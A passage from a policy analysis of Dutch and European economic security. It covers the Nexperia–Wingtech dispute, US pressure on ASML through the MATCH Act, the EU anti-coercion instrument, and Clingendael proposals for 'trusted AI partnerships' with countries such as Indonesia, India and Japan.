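| September | Wingtech seeks 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) from Nexperia and others |
| Early November | Nexperia seeks $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese Nexperia entities, alleging that they built a competing supply chain |
| 11 November | The Enterprise Chamber orders Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million |
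| Mid-November | Court-appointed officials start sounding out investors for a stake in Nexperia |

Wingtech rejects Nexperia's allegations. It plans to appeal against the November order, which it says has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. Nexperia officials deny planning to split the company, but Wingtech claims they proposed doing so, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The company's Dutch and Chinese halves already operate largely separately.

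The dispute casts doubt on the idea that mutual dependence prevents conflict. The Dongguan plant needed wafers from Nexperia's European factories, and the European business needed the plant to turn them into finished chips. This was roughly the reciprocal dependence that Daan Pisa considers safe, but it did not stop either government. Once the conflict began, the Chinese side found other wafers, so the European factories lost some of their leverage.

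It also shows that a chokepoint need not involve advanced technology. Assembling cheap chips became one because carmakers held small stocks and could not quickly approve a substitute. A list of critical technologies such as AI and quantum would not have included it. The supply-chain review that Okano-Heijmans and her co-authors demanded in 2023 might have found it, although they expected China to retaliate for the ASML controls, and China was reacting to something else.

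### ASML under pressure from both sides

The pressure on ASML has also continued. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to two older DUV models. American lawmakers have since proposed the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill that would push allies to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones or face US restrictions. It would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

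The ban on servicing would be especially damaging because machines already in factories need spare parts and regular maintenance. Withholding service can therefore do harm much sooner than withholding deliveries alone. This makes ASML a stronger chokepoint than one would expect from its sales figures, and the US government wants to use it.

The Dutch government first tried cooperation. On 23 June 2026, Sjoerdsma signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for AI and chips, and on the same trip he lobbied in Washington against the MATCH Act (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). The government expects membership to help "retain its leading role in the global chip sector" (*The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance*, 2026). The Commission signed for the EU the same week.

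The bill was still before Congress after the Netherlands joined. In November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill went "far, far too far". The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, gave a similar message during talks in Beijing, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Foreign Minister in Beijing* (2026). The bill's supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not decided by early December.

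The Dutch chapter of the European Think Tank Network on China's *Quest for Strategic Autonomy* (2025) describes American pressure to restrict exports and Chinese pressure to maintain them. The Dutch chapter in the 2026 edition, *Fragmented Europe*, concludes that China's reliance on Dutch technology gives the Netherlands leverage and also makes it vulnerable. Both chapters came from the Clingendael Institute, but they should not be taken as Okano-Heijmans's own view. The 2026 edition names Anouschka Modak, a Clingendael intern, as an author.

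Being indispensable seems to have protected ASML from one kind of coercion, the boycott. China boycotted Lithuanian suppliers but has not boycotted ASML, and it remains a large customer despite years of Dutch export controls. The most likely reason is that a boycott would hurt China's own chip factories most.

ASML's position has given much less protection against the United States, because Washington wants to keep buying the machines while deciding who else may have them. It cares who gets them only because no other company makes them.

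The Netherlands also has trouble using ASML as a counter-threat. Companies that defy the MATCH Act could lose access to American components, software and customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance*, and ASML cannot build its machines without some of those components. Cutting ASML off would also hurt the United States, because American chipmakers need ASML, and this gives the Dutch government some room to refuse. But threatening to withhold machines from American customers would threaten both ASML, which the government wants to protect, and the country's main military ally.

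### The EU's anti-coercion instrument

The protection that Okano-Heijmans wants from the EU exists, at least in law. The anti-coercion instrument, a regulation that took effect in December 2023, covers actual or threatened economic coercion against the EU or a member state. The Netherlands helped shape it, and Lithuania's experience was one of the reasons for it.

The Commission first examines the case, normally for up to four months. The member states then decide by qualified majority whether it amounts to coercion, which usually takes another eight to ten weeks. Next the EU tries to negotiate. If that fails, it can impose tariffs, restrict imports or exports, limit foreign investment, or exclude the country's companies from public contracts. It can also restrict services and the protection of intellectual property, which matters in a dispute with the United States, which sells Europe so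 many digital services.

The EU had not used the instrument by January 2026, when President Trump threatened several European countries with tariffs over Greenland and the French president called for its activation. The instrument's slowness would have been a serious problem in the Nexperia dispute, because China's ban threatened car factories within weeks, while the EU's procedure could have taken half a year to reach a countermeasure. The instrument is more useful for deterring coercion than for restoring supplies that have already stopped.

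The MATCH Act would give the EU time to issue such a warning, and it arguably fits the definition of economic coercion, since it would threaten allies with restrictions unless they changed their export rules. Sjoerdsma is already working with Brussels on the grounds that the bill would affect the whole EU, an approach Okano-Heijmans recommended in 2019 and 2023. Winning the vote would be harder. It requires a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 member states, with 65% of the EU's population, and some of the governments that would have to confront Washington over a Dutch company rely on American troops for their defence.

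## Partners in Asia and a European offer in AI

Even a united EU would need partners outside Europe. In 2023 Okano-Heijmans and colleagues wrote that the EU cannot de-risk its digital economy alone, and that the Netherlands certainly cannot. Second suppliers of raw materials or chips are often in Asia, Africa or the Americas. Restrictions also work better when more countries adopt them, because a buyer refused by one country will try another. Buying from a trusted foreign company can also partly replace the more expensive policy of building a European champion.

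### Choosing partners

The 2023 report groups countries by their strength in digital technology and by how closely their interests and principles match those of the Netherlands, and it gives advice on four of the groups. Digital partners, such as Finland, are strong and like-minded, and the Netherlands should develop technology with them. Friendly competitors, including the United States and India, are also strong but disagree with the Dutch on some subjects, and the report recommends continuing to talk to them. Potential converts and analogue challengers have weaker digital economies and differ more from Europe in interests or principles. Europe should try to "captivate" them with an alternative to the state-led model of China, which the report classes as a digital rival.

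Brazil and Turkey are plausible candidates for captivating, because Okano-Heijmans and her co-authors describe both as large economies willing to deal with China and Russia. Brazil's president, Lula da Silva, visited a Huawei research centre in Shanghai in April 2023 and said he had no "prejudices" about Chinese technology. Brazil and China signed 15 agreements, five of them on technology and digitalisation.

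The groups are rough, because a country can be a partner on one subject and a competitor on another. The rankings behind them can also mislead. One puts China 55th in the world for digital readiness, largely because it measures skills and connections per person. The researchers therefore added a measure of high-quality research, by which China leads in almost every field they looked at.

They propose working with these countries through "multilateralism where possible, minilateralism where needed". Minilateralism is cooperation among a small group of states on one subject. Large bodies can stall when their members are in conflict. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate export controls, became much less useful after Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine.

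By mid-2023 the EU had separate digital agreements with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and the United States. Washington was meanwhile forming small groups, such as the Chip 4 talks with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Okano-Heijmans and her co-authors thought that similar groups on chips or AI would spare Europe from repeating the same discussion with each partner.

They acknowledge that small groups have drawbacks. Fewer governments agree to the result, which matters most for technical standards, because a standard is more useful when more countries adopt it. Officials also warned that governments underestimate the work of keeping many such groups aligned. Japan and South Korea hesitated over Chip 4 because they feared how China would react if they joined forces with Taiwan.

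Okano-Heijmans and her co-authors also thought that Europe was neglecting companies and emerging economies, two allies it needed, by protecting more than it promoted. They saw the same imbalance in the EU's June 2023 economic security strategy. Most businesses and universities still found the new policy unclear, largely because governments had done too little to explain it. The researchers suggested copying a regular Japanese survey of companies on economic security. As for emerging economies, an EU official told them that the Union was good at identifying its own priorities but "not as much in identifying needs" elsewhere. The EU didn't even have a database matching European strengths to those needs.

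Losing one ally makes it harder to keep the other. If European companies do not bid to build a country's data centres or mobile networks, its government cannot choose a European offer.

### Japan and India

In her 2019 article on Japan, Okano-Heijmans writes that the Japanese government, like most in Europe, wanted to avoid choosing between Washington and Beijing. It cooperated conditionally with China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme while effectively banning Huawei from Japan's 5G network. But most Japanese policymakers accepted that they would have to side with the United States if forced to choose, because it protects Japan and keeps more than 50,000 military personnel there.

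That October Japan had signed a trade deal that gave American farmers better access to its beef and pork market. Japan won no tariff cuts on cars and car parts, which made up 35% of its exports to the United States. Okano-Heijmans thought the deal could be seen as an attempt to avoid a worst case for Japan's economy and to please President Trump.

The article includes no requests of Japan, but Okano-Heijmans and Jelle van den Wijngaard ask for much more in their chapter of *Trilateral Imperatives*, edited by Sekiyama, Panda and Shikata (2026). They argue that Japan, India and the EU now have enough in common to work as a group of three. All three have long professed democratic values. All three also worry about China, though Europe has done so for only five to ten years, and doubts about the United States have given them another reason to cooperate.

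Several of the proposals are modest. Japan and the EU plan to warn each other of trouble in chip supply chains, and India could join them. The EU has one supercomputing project with India and a nearly identical one with Japan, so connecting the two would avoid duplicate work. The EU, India and Japan could also develop standards for encryption that a quantum computer cannot break. An American agency that now faces budget cuts has traditionally led this field. Okano-Heijmans and Vera Kranenburg had earlier recommended joint quantum and space research with India and fewer barriers to joint chip research.

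Okano-Heijmans and van den Wijngaard want Europe, Japan and India to shape international AI standards together and to promote models such as Mistral's. The three would also coordinate AI investment in other countries, so that their projects don't compete for the same customers.

Their hope that the three could together build a reliable and profitable chip industry is much less convincing. By their own account, India lacks the infrastructure, Japan lacks skilled workers and steady capital, and labour costs and environmental standards hold Europe back. Indian engineers might ease Japan's shortage of workers, but all three would still need enormous investment.

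Politics may be a bigger obstacle than money. The EU and India did not hold the second meeting of their Trade and Technology Council until February 2025, almost two years after the first. Three institutions on each side share responsibility for the council, while India's National Security Council has overseen the comparable talks with Washington. Another chapter in the book edited by Sekiyama and colleagues lists India among the countries normalising economic relations with Russia, which Europe wants to keep under sanctions.

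Japan would probably join a group that adds to its alliance with the United States, but not one that replaces it. Okano-Heijmans and van den Wijngaard want to keep working with the United States, so their smaller proposals meet that condition.

India will also want something in return. The 2023 report suggests relaxing old export controls on products that India values and that are no longer very sensitive. This is one of the few concessions that Okano-Heijmans and her co-authors say Europe could make to gain a partner.

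### What partner countries want

Global Gateway is the EU's programme for infrastructure and digital investment in partner countries. In *Connecting the Dots*, Gomes and Okano-Heijmans (2025) counted only six digital projects among Global Gateway's 46 flagship projects for 2025. All six were hard infrastructure, such as a chip factory in Malaysia and better connections for the Pacific islands.

Clingendael (2025) wants the EU to add applications for farms, clinics and schools. Few member states can carry out a large infrastructure project alone, but a Dutch company can sell a farming system without waiting for the other 26 countries. Clingendael also expects European digital projects to spread norms such as openness and privacy.

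Gomes and Okano-Heijmans compared Dutch strengths with the needs of Indonesia, South Africa and India, as Clingendael (2023) had done for Kenya, Egypt and Vietnam. All six countries wanted farming technology and cybersecurity.

Their attitudes to China differ, however. Indonesia looks at price first, and it regularly chose Chinese equipment to extend mobile coverage quickly, although it acknowledged the security risks. South Africa sees "virtually no limits" to digital cooperation with China. India is the most promising partner of the three because it is trying to reduce its digital ties with China, and it banned TikTok in 2020. But India also competes with Europe by offering its own digital systems to other countries.

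Gomes and Okano-Heijmans would have Europe offer Indonesia health and education technology instead of large infrastructure. This is sensible because Indonesia has chosen China on price for large infrastructure (their examples are mobile networks and a high-speed railway), and a European application can run on a Chinese network. The application would not make the network more secure, but it would give Indonesia a second supplier for part of the system.

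Their advice on South Africa is weaker. They suggest concrete projects that help the government serve its population without depending on a single partner, and they want the EU to point to its results in India and Brazil. A government that sees little danger in relying on China has little reason to pay extra to avoid it. A European product would have to be better or cheaper to win there.

According to Gomes and Okano-Heijmans, officials in partner countries also know little about Global Gateway, and European embassy staff there seem to use the name rarely. Philips, the Dutch health technology company, sits on Global Gateway's business advisory group but by early 2025 had not joined any announced project.

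### The trusted AI partnership

In a March 2026 brief for the Dutch foreign ministry, Okano-Heijmans and her colleagues apply this matching of strengths and needs to AI through "trusted AI partnerships", in which Europe and a partner country agree on a package of AI tools, skills, infrastructure and governance. They argue that countries need an alternative to American and Chinese models because those models reflect the values and political priorities of their makers.

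The evidence on China is fairly direct. Okano-Heijmans and van den Wijngaard cite the rules on "socialist core values" and note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek censors topics to comply with government wishes. For the United States, they cite the order against "woke" AI and President Trump's February 2026 instruction that federal agencies stop using Anthropic, which had opposed the use of its AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

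The Anthropic case shows that Washington will punish a developer whose limits it dislikes. It also complicates the argument, because the company and the government wanted different things. A foreign customer of an American model may therefore get one that reflects the company's priorities, the government's, or a mixture that changes after a dispute.

The brief gives the partnership six components:

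| Component | What Europe would offer | Possible Dutch contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Talent and capacity building | Training, research exchanges and visas | AI research units in Delft and Amsterdam |
| Governance, regulation and auditing | Help with rules and with checking algorithms | A human rights assessment and a public register of government algorithms |
| Applications for particular sectors | Tools for farming, health, education and cybersecurity | Companies already strong in these sectors |
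| AI infrastructure | Investment in computing, cloud services and energy | Data centres, networks and cables |
| Critical resources | Investment in mining and processing | Technology transfer and finance |
| Human-centred approach | Transparent systems that customers can adapt or leave | Support for open-source software |

Critical resources are what Europe most clearly wants in return. It needs raw materials from more countries, and many countries that have them want to process the ore at home. The brief cites Japan, which announced in March 2026 that it would use development aid to support rare-earth refining in Malaysia.

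Okano-Heijmans and colleagues propose that Europe make different offers to different partners. Europe would work with technologically advanced countries such as Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada to develop parts of the AI supply chain, ideally parts that others cannot do without, and to agree on a common approach to governance. It would offer developing countries alternatives to the dominant models and help them govern and audit AI. India appears in both groups, as a co-developer of AI and as a customer for Dutch farming technology.

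They also want EU members to specialise within a joint European offer. Germany could contribute robotics, Estonia digital public services and Denmark expertise in governance. This would prevent all 27 members from each offering a mediocre version of everything. But a government would sometimes have to recommend another member's companies over its own, which trade ministers do not usually do on visits abroad.

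### Six steps to an Indonesian greenhouse

The brief lays out six steps for setting up a partnership. Suppose the Netherlands wanted to offer Indonesian vegetable growers an AI tool that reads greenhouse sensors and advises on water, fertiliser and disease.

The Netherlands would first identify its niche, which is easy here because Dutch companies are strong in greenhouses and precision farming. It would then choose a partner country. Indonesia qualifies because it has technological ambitions and the Netherlands already treats it as a priority for trade and aid.

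Indonesia's needs take more work to assess. The country wants farming technology because of climate change and population growth, but a Dutch company would still have to find out what growers on Java can afford. That might be a phone application for a plastic tunnel rather than a glasshouse full of sensors.

The fourth step is to map what other countries offer, and the project could easily fail at this step. If a Chinese company sells sensors and software together for half the price, the Dutch tool must either save growers enough to cover the difference or work with the Chinese sensors. Okano-Heijmans and colleagues explore the other early steps for the Netherlands but not this one. *Connecting the Dots* looks at China's position in Indonesia, but its main example is network equipment. For a customer that puts price first, a comparison of actual AI products and their prices should come before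 any promise of a partnership.

If the comparison goes well, the fifth step pairs Dutch capabilities with Indonesian needs. The package might include the tool, training for Indonesian agronomists and an agreement on who controls the farm data. Global Gateway could help coordinate and finance it, although its digital projects had not included AI when the brief appeared. The sixth step is to keep updating the offer, for example by changing the underlying model when a better or cheaper one comes out.

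### European tools on foreign models

That underlying model is the hardest part of the proposal. In December 2026 the strongest models available to the public are American, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. A Dutch company that wants its greenhouse tool to work well will be tempted to use one of them. If it did, Indonesia might be getting American or Chinese AI under a Dutch label rather than an alternative.

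If a Dutch supplier used a closed American model, Indonesia would still be exposed to decisions made in Washington or by the model's developer. A backup model, which the hospital also needed for its chatbot, would be worth paying for in a cybersecurity service that has to work every night, but it is less important for a grower, who can probably manage without advice for a week.

Indonesia could not be cut off from a Chinese open-weight model running on its own machines. The data could also stay in the country, and Indonesian engineers could adapt the model. Heijmans and colleagues want much the same qualities when they ask for tools that partners can adjust themselves. Their preference for open models could therefore lead partners to Chinese ones.

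How much this matters depends on the use. The argument from political values is strongest for education, because a model that tutors pupils in history has many occasions to express socialist core values. It is weakest for farming, one of the two Dutch specialities that all six countries want, because those values rarely come up in advice on growing tomatoes. In cybersecurity the concern is whether the model misses certain attacks or contains hidden flaws, which is hard to establish even when the model runs on one's own computer.

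A European model would avoid dependence on both powers, and the brief recommends Mistral's Le Chat. But Le Chat is a chatbot service, so a government that relies on it depends on a company in Paris. Mistral's downloadable models would serve the purpose better. For a narrow task such as recognising leaf disease, they need not be the best in the world if the Dutch company has good data to train them on. For open-ended work, such as finding weaknesses in a ministry's software, a partner would notice much sooner that they fall short of the best models.

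Japan, India and the EU could try to build a complete third AI stack, with their own chips, cloud services and models. Okano-Heijmans and van den Wijngaard lean towards this option when they call it "essential" that the three develop alternatives to American and Chinese technology. A complete stack would give partner countries the most independence but, like EuroStack, it would be very expensive. The 2026 brief suggests a more achievable option, a European menu of applications and skills that can work with several models. Partners could then choose between models and change supplier more easily, but they would still depend on American and Chinese technology.

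Auditing may be Europe's best product in this market, because Europe can offer it without having a leading AI model. An Indonesian agency that knows how to test models for bias, errors and leaks can check American, Chinese and European ones. Auditing is seldom a country's first priority, so it makes sense to sell it with farming or health tools that countries already want. The Dutch would be more persuasive if they followed their own advice faster. Okano-Heijmans and colleagues admit that the government has been slow to carry out its policy of making its software open by default.

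European policy has partly moved in the direction they recommend. In *The European toolbox on international digital connectivity*, a brief from the development think tank ECDPM, Karaki, Muscat and Teevan (2026) describe EU digital diplomacy as advancing quickly. The Commission is exploring new digital dialogues with developing and emerging economies and may upgrade some existing ones to partnerships. National leaders have shown less interest, and only Luxembourg sent its head of government to the second Global Gateway Forum in 2025. Karaki and colleagues want the EU and its members to coordinate their diplomacy and investment better, which the common European menu would also require.

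Pax Silica, which the Netherlands and the EU joined in June, is broadly the kind of small, focused group that Okano-Heijmans recommends. But membership of this American-led alliance complicates Europe's offer to Indonesia. A Dutch diplomat can offer Indonesia a second supplier and help with checking the first, but can hardly promise independence from American technology while the Netherlands also relies on it.
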